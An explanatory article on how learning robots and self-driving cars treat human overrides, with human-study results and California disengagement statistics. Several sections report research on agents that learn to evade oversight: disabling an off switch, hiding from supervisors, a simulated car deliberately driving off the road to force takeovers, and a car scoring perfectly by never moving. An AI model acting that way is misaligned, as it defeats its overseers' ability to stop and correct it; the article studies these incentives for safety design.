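# How learning agents should treat human overrides: evidence from robotics and self-driving cars

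## What a human override is and how a learning agent can respond

A self-driving car on a test run drifts towards the edge of the road. The test driver takes the wheel, steers back to the middle of the lane and returns control to the software. This is an override, meaning any act by which a person replaces, changes or stops what a machine was about to do. The person who watches the machine and can step in is its supervisor. Supervisors of robot arms override them with a joystick, a push of the hand or a stop button.

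If the car's software learns from experience, it will use the record of that drive, so its designers have to decide what the episode should teach. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, discuss nearly the same case, a rally car that starts to skid off the track until an expert recovers it. They want the car to learn both how to recover and that the middle of the track is better than the edge. But the car could also learn nothing, or learn that the edge is safe because somebody always rescues it there. If it is penalized for takeovers, it could learn to drive where nobody can reach the wheel. Which lesson it learns depends on the learning method and on what the software records.

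### Policies, rewards and values

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. For a car, the situation (called the "state" in technical writing) might be camera images and the current speed, and the action might be a steering angle and brake pressure. The policy is often a neural network, and learning means adjusting it.

In imitation learning, engineers collect pairs of situations and human actions and train the policy network to produce the same action in the same situation. The simplest version is called behavioural cloning. Its known weakness is that a small error takes the machine into a situation the human never encountered, where the examples give no guidance and the next error is larger. People who use imitation learning find overrides appealing because overrides supply examples from the situations where the machine gets into trouble.

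In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after each step and searches by trial and error for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. The reward can be very sparse. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) taught robot arms to insert memory cards and assemble a shelf using a reward that came only when the task was complete.

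An agent that looked no further than the next reward would do badly at such tasks, so most methods also estimate a value function, written Q. It gives the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes action *a* in situation *s*:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps ahead adds 8.1. After each step, the agent moves its estimate towards the reward it just received plus γ times the estimated value of what follows. These updates pass value back from outcomes to the actions that led to them, including any gain or loss that comes with an override, which is the source of most problems with overrides.

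### Kinds of override

An emergency stop only halts the machine. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which presents a set of miniature test worlds for learning agents, refers to the big red button on many physical robots. A stop may show that something was wrong, but it does not show what the machine should have done.

In a takeover, the person controls the machine for a time and then hands back control. Under a fairly typical rule from *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robot hands, the operator steps in when the current motion is likely to cause failure, damage or a departure from the task that the robot cannot undo, and lets go once the robot can recover by itself. A takeover thus includes a correction, meaning the action the person carries out in place of the agent's.

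With a robot arm, the person may not need to take control. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) give the example of an arm that carries a coffee mug too high above a table while someone sits nearby. The person pushes the arm down while its motors keep working. The two forces add up, so both the person and the robot shape the resulting movement.

Shared autonomy makes such mixing the normal state of affairs. In their review of the field, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, distinguish mode switching, where control passes wholly from one party to the other, from continuous blending, where the machine carries out a weighted average of the two commands:

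final command = (1 − α) × human command + α × machine command

At α = 0 the human has full control, and at α = 1 the machine does. The weight can change from moment to moment. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lowers the robot's share of control when the two commands point in different directions, when the policy is in an unfamiliar situation, or when the person pushes harder on the controls.

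Whether an override happens during training or after deployment also matters. During training, overrides protect the equipment and teach the agent, and they usually become rarer as the policy improves. After deployment, the supervisor may be a customer, or there may be no supervisor. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, point out that if a supervisor keeps a car on the road during training but not afterwards, the policy must not come to rely on that help. Agents can also keep learning after deployment. The survey of earlier work in *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes Sirius, a system for deployed robots that treats takeovers both as examples to copy and as evidence of how far people trust the robot, and reweights its training data accordingly.

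### The executed action and what the learner records

For stops and takeovers, control is all or nothing, and one line of arithmetic covers both. In the notation of Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, the action that reaches the car is

â = I × a_h + (1 − I) × a_n

where a_n is the action that the agent's policy chose, a_h is the human's action, and I equals 1 if the person steps in and 0 if not. The executed action â is the human's if there is an override and the agent's otherwise. For an emergency stop, a_h is always "halt".

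The formula contains two human decisions, whether to step in and what to do then. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) models them separately. One function gives the probability that the person intervenes, given what has happened over the last few moments, and another gives the person's action. The separation is useful because a supervisor may be right that the robot is in trouble but still handle the controls clumsily.

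After an override, a learner can record the action its policy chose, the action that was executed, or both. This decision can greatly affect what it learns. Suppose that at the road edge the policy chose to hold the wheel straight, but the driver steered left and the car ended up safely in its lane. A learner that records the executed action credits the good outcome to steering left, but one that records only the chosen action wrongly credits it to holding the wheel straight, the action the driver had to correct.

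More generally, Langlois and Everitt point out that if the learning algorithm is given the action the agent chose, rather than the modified one, the agent will learn to allow for overrides as it would for a slippery surface. Designers sometimes want this. In one of the test worlds of Leike and colleagues, the agent can walk over a bottle of whisky, which earns a small reward but makes many of its later moves random. A sensible agent allows for that effect and avoids the whisky. In another, a supervisor may interrupt the agent unless it first disables its off switch, and a safe agent should not change its route because it might be interrupted. When Langlois and Everitt ran four learning algorithms in both worlds, those that left the switch alone drank the whisky, and those that avoided the whisky disabled the switch. The algorithms could not distinguish a supervisor's interruption from the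 whisky's effect, so they either allowed for both or for neither. The designer has to make that distinction by deciding what information the algorithm receives.

Several systems keep the fuller record. Li, Peng and Zhou store the agent's choice, the human's action and the fact of the override. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study with 96 robots, marks every recorded frame as human or machine. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the software keeps querying the policy while the person has control. It later pairs these "shadow" predictions with the movements the robot actually made, so that the learner can compare a worse course of action with a better one. The policy stays fixed while people collect the data, and the learning happens afterwards.

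### Five ways to respond

The designer can have the agent ignore the override, so that the machine stops or yields but learns nothing from it. The arm with the coffee mug would treat the push as a disturbance and return to its old path when the person lets go, so the person would have to push again. Losey and colleagues think this wastes information. With an emergency stop, however, the designers may want the agent to keep learning its task as if nobody would ever stop it again.

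In imitation, the learner uses the content of the override by adding the correction to its training examples. *Learning from Fleet Experience* includes only stretches in which a human supplied every action, to exclude the hesitation and jerks that occur around the time control switches. Under blended control, there may be no purely human action to copy, and Smith and colleagues train on the blended action that the robot executed.

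In inference, the agent uses the override to work out what the person wants. Losey and colleagues assume that the person has an objective the robot cannot see, such as a certain weighting of "keep the cup upright" against "stay close to the table". Each push is evidence about those weights, and the robot can apply what it has learned to the rest of the task. Spencer and colleagues also treat the absence of an override as evidence, taking every stretch in which the expert leaves the car alone as a sign that its driving there was good enough.

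The designer can also treat the override as a penalty and use only its timing. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, give a reward of −1 to the step just before the person intervenes and 0 to all others, then train the agent on these rewards with reinforcement learning. They argue that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has noticed a real problem, but a car that copied the driver would learn to slam on the brakes instead of staying out of such situations. Li, Peng and Zhou scale the penalty by how far the agent's action pointed away from the human's. Teegavarapu and colleagues instead add a *bonus* to the steps in which the person has control, to draw the agent towards what the person showed it.

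Finally, the agent can learn to predict overrides. The *RLIF* paper cites a navigation robot from 2020 that uses a model to predict where its user will stop it and avoids those places. These responses are easy to combine, and many working systems use two or more.

### Avoiding overrides and provoking them

Each response changes what the agent gains or loses when a person steps in, and so can give it an incentive to bring about fewer overrides or more of them. An incentive here means that a behaviour raises the number the learning method maximises, and doesn't imply that the machine has a wish or plan. Leike and colleagues give the example of an emergency stop after which the agent receives 0 reward. If the agent's expected reward from continuing is positive, it does better by preventing the stop, and if that reward is negative, it does better by getting itself stopped. It has no incentive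 either way only when the expected reward is exactly 0.

Avoiding overrides is often harmless, and often the goal. A car that keeps to the middle of its lane gives the driver no reason to take the wheel. Avoidance becomes harmful when the agent escapes supervision or gives up the task. Langlois and Everitt give hiding from oversight and disabling an off switch in advance as examples of escaping supervision. A car that never leaves the car park has given up the task, yet under a reward of −1 per override and 0 otherwise it gets a perfect score unless someone overrides it for standing still. The number of overrides falls in all these cases, so a falling count cannot by itself show that the agent has improved.

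General guidance on AI agents tries to ensure that they are designed so they cannot escape supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks that operators be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, and that the agent be unable to tamper with the controls for doing so. Even then, an agent may still have reason to avoid places where people use those controls. Safe interruptibility is a stricter standard, under which the agent should learn neither to seek interruptions nor to avoid them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies this standard to agents built on language models.

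A less obvious danger is that the agent learns to provoke overrides. Li, Peng and Zhou describe a simulated car near the edge of the road that deliberately drives off it, because this forces the human to take over and drive well. Their value function measured how well the car and the human did together, so it missed that the agent failed without the human. A bonus for human control can do similar damage, because a value function also credits the actions that lead to a reward. Teegavarapu and colleagues warn that the bonus would therefore reinforce the actions that made the person step in, and they use a second value function to contain it. Even a plain task reward carries some of this risk. Luo and colleagues, who work on robot arms, advise operators against repeated long interventions that end in success, because these inflate the value estimates early in training.

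### A delivery robot at a fork

The responses can be compared using one example, in which a delivery robot chooses between a short route and a long route. A completed run gives a reward of 10 on the short route and 6 on the long route. The supervisor stops half the runs on the short route, and a stopped run gives a reward of 0. Nobody stops the robot on the long route.

The example adapts one from *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), in which a robot can fetch boxes from outside a warehouse for a reward of 1 or sort boxes inside for 0.6. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, for a reward of 0. The rewards are correct and the operator wants the boxes fetched, so a shutdown doesn't mean the robot chose wrongly. The fork example leaves the reason for the stops open. The supervisor may be making way for pedestrians and be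 happy for the robot to keep using the short route, or may not want it there at all. The rewards and the stops look the same to the robot in both cases.

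## When and why people take over from robots

Drivers take over from a car for an even wider range of reasons than the supervisor has for stopping the delivery robot. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and of FSD Beta, which extends Autopilot beyond highways, about why they switch these systems off.

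Many of the answers described bad driving, such as the car jerking the wheel, creeping into intersections or steering towards traffic in the next lane. But some drivers took over because they enjoy driving on mountain roads, or because they were in a hurry and the car was too cautious and law-abiding. Others felt embarrassed in front of other road users or had a nervous passenger. Several switched FSD Beta off when they were tired, because it needs close watching. Some accidentally disengaged Autopilot by turning the wheel too hard.

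A learner that records only the takeover cannot tell these cases apart. If it treats the hurried driver's takeover as evidence of a mistake, it learns to break the speed limit.

Even a takeover for safety is ambiguous, because it prevents the outcome that would have shown whether it was needed. One driver, describing a left turn through a gap in oncoming traffic, was "just not willing to find out" whether the car would manage it. Nordhoff and De Winter accept that some such takeovers may have been unnecessary. The takeover does show that the driver was no longer confident enough to let the car continue, but that confidence depends on the driver as well as the car. We can't tell from the interviews how common each reason is, since the participants were volunteers from online Tesla communities and 91% of them were men.

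### What happens just before a takeover

A simulator can record takeovers as they happen, so researchers don't have to rely on people's memories as they do in interviews. In the *Q-OIL* human study, Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm while it learned three manipulation tasks, producing 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. All the participants had some experience of controlling robots remotely. They watched two camera views and could take over with a 3D mouse.

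The researchers scored the moves afterwards with the value functions of a skilled policy they had trained for each task. Q\*(s, a) gives the value of an action, and V\*(s) gives the value of the situation itself, assuming skilled play from there on.

If people reacted to single bad actions, the robot's actions at the moments of takeover should score worse than its other actions. They scored almost the same. The difference lay in the recent trend, which the researchers measured as progress over the last *k* steps:

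progress = V\*(s now) − V\*(s *k* steps ago)

The arm made less progress before takeovers than at other times, for every participant and every task. People stepped in when it had stopped making progress or was undoing it. A takeover is therefore better interpreted as a judgement on a stretch of behaviour than on the last action in it.

According to the paper, participants intervened when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress, but the researchers had first introduced them to an "intervention protocol". If the protocol included that criterion, the result partly reflects the instructions.

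The corrections were also worse than one might expect. The researchers scored each human action by how much longer it made the route to the goal:

score = steps to the goal after this action ÷ steps to the goal after the best action

People chose worse actions when correcting the robot than when demonstrating the whole task. On a scale where a perfect action scores 1 and higher scores are worse, corrections averaged 3.16 and demonstrations 1.91. In 30% of takeover segments, the arm ended up further from success than when the person took control. Corrections still helped on balance, though only slightly for some people. The person's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant.

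People also steered the robot towards solutions other than the one it finally learned. For example, a person might grasp an object from the left while the policy was converging on a grasp from the right. Both approaches succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time, and the supervisor could not see which one the policy was converging on. A policy that copies every correction then trains on contradictory examples, so the *Q-OIL* algorithm uses corrections only as hints about where to explore.

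### Models of the decision to step in

Experiments with real supervisors are slow, so researchers often test learning methods on simulated ones. They need a rule for when the simulated person steps in, and a wrong rule can favour the wrong method. The crudest rule is random intervention at a fixed rate:

P(step in) = ρ

A second rule looks at the gap in action value. The simulated person compares the robot's action with a good reference action and is likely to step in when the difference exceeds a threshold δ:

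Q(s, a_ref) − Q(s, a_robot) > δ

*RLIF* uses a model of this type, which assumes that the person reacts to the robot's current action. But a real supervisor usually has to decide before seeing that action, because a robot cannot check every movement with a human first.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, therefore replace the robot's actual action with the one the person expects. They give the example of an arm moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. Someone who expects a collision is likely to step in if the jar is glass, and less likely if it is plastic. The effort of stepping in matters too. Their formula combines all of this:

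P(step in) = Φ( Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a_r)] − c )

Here a_h is the action the person would take, E[Q(s, a_r)] is the average value of the actions the person expects from the robot, and the constant c is the effort of intervening. The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns the result into a probability, which makes this a probit model. If c is 2 and moving the arm away from the glass jar is worth 4 more than what the person expects the robot to do, the probability of a takeover is Φ(2), or about 98%. If the difference for the plastic jar is 1, the probability is Φ(−1), or about 16%.

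The formula also lets us learn from times when nobody takes over. If nobody intervenes near the glass jar, the person probably expected the arm to miss it, but we learn little if nobody intervenes near the plastic jar. *MILE* can learn from both takeovers and their absence without a reward. It assumes that people choose an action with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the action's value, so differences in value equal differences in log probability. It can then use this record to train two networks together, one for the policy and one for the person's expectations of the robot.

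*MILE* trained a real robot arm to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole, reaching 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each. In a study with ten participants, it predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network classifier. It also beat other learning methods in simulation, but this is weaker evidence because the simulated people followed *MILE*'s own model of intervention. Korkmaz and Bıyık also concede that the model uses only the current state, whereas a real person may wait for the robot to fail in a recoverable way before taking control.

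Teegavarapu and colleagues build the recent past into the rule:

P(step in) = α if V\*(s now) − V\*(s *k* steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

When α is larger than β, people are more likely to take over if progress falls below the threshold δ. If δ is 0.05, an arm whose value has risen only from 0.40 to 0.41 counts as stalled. The researchers chose one *k* and one δ for all participants and tasks, then tested the model on human data they held back. In the table, precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of actual takeovers that the model predicted.

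| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Gap in action value | 0.114 | 0.449 |
| Progress | 0.175 | 0.606 |
| Probit (*MILE*) | not tested | not tested |

The progress model did best, but it still raised nearly five false alarms for every takeover it predicted correctly. It leaves out most of what makes a person step in at a particular moment.

The progress model did better at predicting which learning methods work with real people. Four participants supervised six methods on two tasks, 48 runs in all, and the researchers ranked the methods by final success rate. They then repeated the exercise with simulated supervisors. Only the progress model reproduced the human ranking exactly, with a rank correlation of 1.0. Under the value-gap model, for example, an imitation method called HG-DAgger looked better than it did with real people.

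This is a very small test. A perfect match is unlikely to be pure luck, since six methods can be ordered in 720 ways, but the human ranking comes from four people, and a few more runs could have changed it. Three of the six methods are also close variants of one another (*Q-OIL*, *Q-OIL* without its imitation term, and *Q-OIL* without its bonus). I think the result is a good reason to prefer the progress model to the other two tested, but it isn't evidence for or against the probit model.

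### Late and inconsistent timing

People need time to notice a problem and reach for the controls. In the following made-up example, a robot acts ten times a second, and the person reacts one second after the robot makes a mistake. As in *RLIF*, the step just before a takeover gets a penalty of −1.

| Time | What happens | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The gripper closes on the rim of a cup, a bad grip | 0 |
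| 0.1–0.8 s | The arm lifts and the cup begins to slip | 0 |
| 0.9 s | The arm starts to lower the cup back to the table | −1 |
| 1.0 s | The person takes over | |

The penalty falls on lowering the cup, which was the robot's only sensible action. A value function later assigns part of the penalty to earlier steps, but with a discount factor of 0.9, the bad grip nine steps earlier receives only 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, of it. An imitation learner that treats steps without an override as approved does even worse, because it counts the bad grip as a good example.

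The delay before people intervene varies, so a designer cannot reliably put the penalty on the bad grip by moving it back nine steps, as they could if the delay were always one second. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robots failing at manipulation tasks. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would intervene. For both operators, more than half of the interventions differed by over 10 frames (a third of a second) between viewings of the same video. For the less consistent operator, 13% differed by more than 100 frames (3.3 seconds), which is a long time for a robot that acts many times a second. The experiment measured how much the timing varied, not how late it was, and two people watching recordings may behave differently from someone holding the controls.

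*GAINS* deals with this by learning a range of possible future rewards for each action instead of a single average. If an action sometimes leads to a takeover and sometimes to success, the estimate includes both possibilities. The robot compares the lower part of each action's range and picks the action whose bad outcomes are least bad. In a simulated box-arranging task with human-timed interventions, the method reached 94% success, well ahead of *RLIF*, and it did worse with a single average. The gain can't be credited to timing alone, since the range also covers every other source of uncertainty, and the method never identifies which action caused the takeover.

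### Why silence is not approval

Like Spencer and colleagues, Korkmaz and Bıyık argue that a person who chooses not to intervene is telling the robot that its actions were good enough. This depends on the person having made a choice. A supervisor may also fail to intervene because they have not noticed the problem yet, expect the robot to recover, or are looking at a phone.

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how often people leave a robot's mistakes uncorrected. Each of 60 participants watched a robot arm try to place 64 coloured shapes into matching holes. The researchers scripted every movement, so they knew which attempts would fail without help. One version of the robot would succeed unaided in 75% of attempts and the other in 25%.

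Participants missed 2.8% of the good robot's failures and 11.3% of the poor robot's, although Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the better robot and miss more of its mistakes. Participants also corrected the good robot needlessly in 9.8% of the attempts that would have succeeded, against 2.0% for the poor one. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail.

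The paper advises designers to trust silence less when the robot is competent. It reports that 7.1% of uncorrected attempts were failures with the good robot, compared with 4.1% with the poor one. These figures are hard to reconcile with the miss rates. The poor robot was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 attempts, so a miss rate of 11.3% leaves about 5 uncorrected failures alongside about 16 uncorrected successes. By this calculation, silence was wrong roughly a quarter of the time with the poor robot and about 1% of the time with the good one, so it was less reliable with the poor robot.

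But the participants had strong reasons to pay attention. They believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded, and even the good robot was on course to fail in one of every four attempts. Someone supervising a self-driving car may wait hours or weeks for a serious mistake.

Attention seems to suffer under those conditions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed ten people who drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which controls speed and keeps the car in its lane. After a month with the system, the drivers were over three times as likely to show signs of inattention as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel, according to the corrected figures in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). A later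 analysis of 29 drivers, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, found a similar rise in two of the three groups, while the third was highly distracted from the beginning.

The evidence is mixed. AAA Foundation (2023) found signs that drivers had a higher mental workload under partial automation than in manual driving, and may have been paying more attention to the road. This result came from an experimental session, and the effect of six to eight weeks of practice on workload varied by type of road. The result is consistent with the IIHS finding that inattention was no more common with automation when people first received the cars.

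The best-documented case of a supervisor failing to intervene in time is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A test car run by Uber's self-driving division hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The system was designed not to use emergency braking to soften an unavoidable crash, and relied on the operator to intervene. The operator looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up with one second left and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

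The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. On the night of the crash, she looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She once looked down for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash happened one lap later. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and also blamed Uber for poor oversight. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars about five months before the crash, and supervisors rarely reviewed video from the driver-facing cameras.

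The NTSB connects this to older research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail, a tendency it calls automation complacency. This is a problem for any method that learns from the absence of overrides. As the machine improves, periods without overrides make up more of the data, but the person supervising it watches less closely.

As a rough illustration, suppose that an attentive supervisor stays silent during 95% of good stretches of driving and 10% of bad ones. Silence is then 9.5 times as likely during good driving as during bad. If the supervisor looks away 34% of the time, as in Tempe, and never intervenes while doing so, the chance of silence rises to about 97% for good driving and 41% for bad, and the ratio falls to 2.4. A learner that assumed full attention would treat each silence as far stronger evidence of good driving than it was.

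Designers can improve the data by recording more than the takeover itself. Uber already asked its test-car operators to mark each takeover as "Critical", for a potentially hazardous situation, or "Autonomy", for odd but harmless behaviour by the software. After the crash, Uber returned to two operators per car and added cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. A learner with access to the gaze record could discard periods without a takeover when nobody was awake or attentive enough to intervene.

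The gaze record has to be accurate, though, and in customers' cars it often isn't. In 2026 the NTSB found that overreliance on automation had contributed to two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. CNN (2026) reported that neither the drivers nor the software braked or steered away, and that the driver monitoring missed glances away from the road. Systems that check for hands on the wheel have a similar weakness. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president warns that drivers who are taught that attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do exactly that. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a US congressman asked the federal road safety regulator whether Tesla's driver monitoring works at all.

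## What the disengagement records of self-driving cars measure

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report their disengagements, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the results every year. In February 2020, Claims Journal described the figures as the only standardised measure of the technology available to the US public. The DMV ended the reports in April 2026 because it no longer considered them the best guide to safety.

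### The legal definition

*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as switching off the self-driving mode when the system had detected a failure of the technology or when safe driving required the test driver to take manual control immediately. For cars without a driver, the definition covered cases in which safety required someone to turn the technology off. Companies had to describe the cause of each disengagement, the type of road, and whether the software, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it.

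The definition combined two different kinds of event. In a report covering the 14 months to November 2015, Google listed 272 failures that its software had detected and 69 takeovers that its test drivers had chosen to make for safety, according to Automotive Fleet. Only the 69 takeovers were cases where a person judged that the car was not safe to leave alone.

A self-driving system can also create danger by switching itself off. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road sign within 2.5 seconds of its software shutting down, according to the California State Assembly's background paper for a legislative hearing, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The software had mistaken a harmless rounding error for an error in the car's location. This shutdown and a nervous driver's touch on the brake each add one to a count of disengagements.

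Whether a takeover by the driver counts depends on whether safety "requires" it. The Tesla driver who was not willing to find out whether the car would manage a left turn could not have known whether it did. The regulator has also described the rule inconsistently. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 changes, says that companies had to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the regulation itself was narrower. In practice each company decided what to count, as The Robot Report noted in its coverage of the 2023 figures. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) had already called disengagements a "messy statistic" for the same reason.

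The reports also left out a lot of driving. According to the California DMV's last annual release, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), companies did not have to include simulation, private roads, other states or any driving under a deployment permit, which allows a company to run a commercial service. Systems below Level 3 on the scale of the engineering society SAE International were exempt too. A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed, but a person must supervise it throughout. A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions, and a person must be ready to take over when it signals. Tesla's Full Self-Driving counted as Level 2, as The Robot Report pointed out, so the takeovers that Nordhoff and De Winter's interviewees described would not have appeared in California's figures.

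### The last annual figures

Test cars covered more than 9 million miles in California between December 2024 and November 2025, about 4.2 million of them driverless. The year before, only 552,895 of about 4.5 million test miles were driverless, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in* (2025). So the share of test miles with nobody at the wheel to take over rose from 12% to nearly half in one year. According to the California State Assembly paper, Waymo drove 61.5 million commercial miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, more than twice the test miles that all companies reported for roughly the same years.

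The company totals below come from DMV data compiled in Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. Consumer Watchdog is an advocacy group that used the figures to argue against a ballot measure sponsored by Uber. The last column, calculated from the counts, shows how far chance alone could move each result.

| Company and year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% interval |
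|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox, 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 39,000–99,000 |
| Waymo, 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 17,000–22,000 |
| Nuro, 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 570–740 |
| Nuro, 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 | 1,700–2,500 |

The three companies' miles for 2025 add up to 4.7 million, close to the statewide total for miles driven with a test driver on board, so these figures appear to leave out driverless miles. Leaving them out is right, because including driverless miles when calculating the rate of test drivers' takeovers would make any company look better.

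If disengagements happen independently and at a steady rate, their count follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of 10 is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 5 to 18. A small company with 10 disengagements in 100,000 miles would report 10,000 miles per disengagement, but its underlying rate could be anywhere from one per 5,400 miles to one per 21,000. If it recorded 6 the next year over the same distance, its reported figure would rise by two thirds, which could easily be due to chance. The real uncertainty is probably larger because disengagements cluster. For example, roadworks that the software handles badly can cause several in a day.

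Even a count of zero disengagements is weak evidence of reliability when the car has driven only a few miles. In 2019, Tesla reported a single 12-mile trip in California without a disengagement. A car that needed a takeover every 4 miles on average would still complete a trip of that length without one about one time in twenty.

### Why Nuro's figure fell

Nuro's fall from 2,044 to 646 miles per disengagement was not due to chance, since the two intervals are far apart. The figures don't show the cause. The software may have become worse, the cars may have driven on harder roads, or the test drivers may have become more cautious.

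A change in routes alone could produce a fall of this size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car's software needs a takeover every 5,000 miles on quiet roads and every 500 miles in a busy city. A company that does 85% of its testing on quiet roads will report about 2,100 miles per disengagement. If it cuts that share to 25%, the figure drops to about 650, even though the software hasn't changed.

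The rate would also get worse if a company told its drivers to take over whenever they felt unsure, even though the testing would become safer. Nuro was preparing a robotaxi service in San Francisco with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, which could have brought a new vehicle, more difficult streets and more careful drivers together. Consumer Watchdog treats the fall as evidence that the technology is unproven. The fall is a good reason to ask Nuro for an explanation, but the totals are equally consistent with a company that has begun to test its cars where they perform poorly.

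Waymo's figure has the opposite problem of changing too little. It reported 13,219 miles per disengagement for 2019 and 19,234 for 2025, an improvement of less than 50%. In early 2020, it served about 1,500 paying users in suburban Phoenix, usually with a driver on board. By September 2025, it was providing over a million driverless trips a month in California. A plausible explanation is that a company removes test drivers first where its cars drive well, so the remaining drivers supervise new software, new vehicles and new places. The rate would then describe the hardest part of the company's driving, which keeps changing.

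The disengagement rate also could not show how a car would behave without a test driver. Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, had the second-best rate among the leading companies in 2019, at 12,221 miles per disengagement. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of one of Cruise's driverless cars, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. A test driver would probably have kept the car stopped, and this would have been recorded as another disengagement.

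### What a published rate rewards

If investors and journalists rank companies by miles per disengagement, a company can rise in the ranking without improving its software. It can test on easier roads, count fewer events as disengagements, or use drivers who hesitate to step in. A machine trained on disengagements, such as the navigation robot LaND, can likewise lower the count by staying on easy terrain.

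There is good evidence that the route affects how often disengagements happen. Claims Journal reported that they were more common in congested cities than on highways. But this doesn't show that any company chose easier roads to improve its figure, and at least one company, Cruise, did all its California testing on difficult roads in San Francisco, with its hills, cable cars and complicated junctions.

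Companies also counted disengagements differently, though it is not documented that they narrowed their definitions on purpose. Apple's average rose from about one mile per disengagement to 118 in a single year, while the company sharply cut its test mileage. The increase probably reflects some change in what Apple tested or counted as well as better software, but the two averages are not enough to confirm this.

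The claim about reluctant drivers rests on argument. Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving team and was running the rival company Aurora in 2020, told Claims Journal that measuring by disengagement rate creates an "odd incentive", because drivers feel pressure when they decide whether to take over. He described no incident and gave no measurements. If he is right, this is the most dangerous of the three effects, because a driver who waits too long can cause a crash, while an easy route or a narrow definition only distorts the statistics.

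Other companies objected that the number did not measure what people used it to judge. Waymo stated in 2020 that the number gave no relevant insight into its system's abilities and did not distinguish Waymo from its competitors. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's founder, called it a "myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial service, and proposed reviewing large amounts of raw video instead. The DMV agreed that the reports were not meant for comparing companies.

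The companies had an interest in dismissing a measure that made them look bad, and they were not consistent. A year before Waymo dismissed it, the company published a blog post, mentioned by Robohub, about improving from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in self-driving vehicles, told Claims Journal that some of the objections were valid but others seemed disingenuous, because the companies did not adequately explain their disengagements.

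The argument for keeping the reports was that the public had little other information. Consumer Watchdog called crash and disengagement reports "a window into the state of self-driving technology" in a statement quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International after the release of the 2017 figures. It wanted such disclosure to continue when the cars entered public use. The California Legislature's *CA AB3061*, a bill from the 2023–24 session, would have required quarterly summaries of mileage, unplanned stops and other incidents, and made the DMV publish them.

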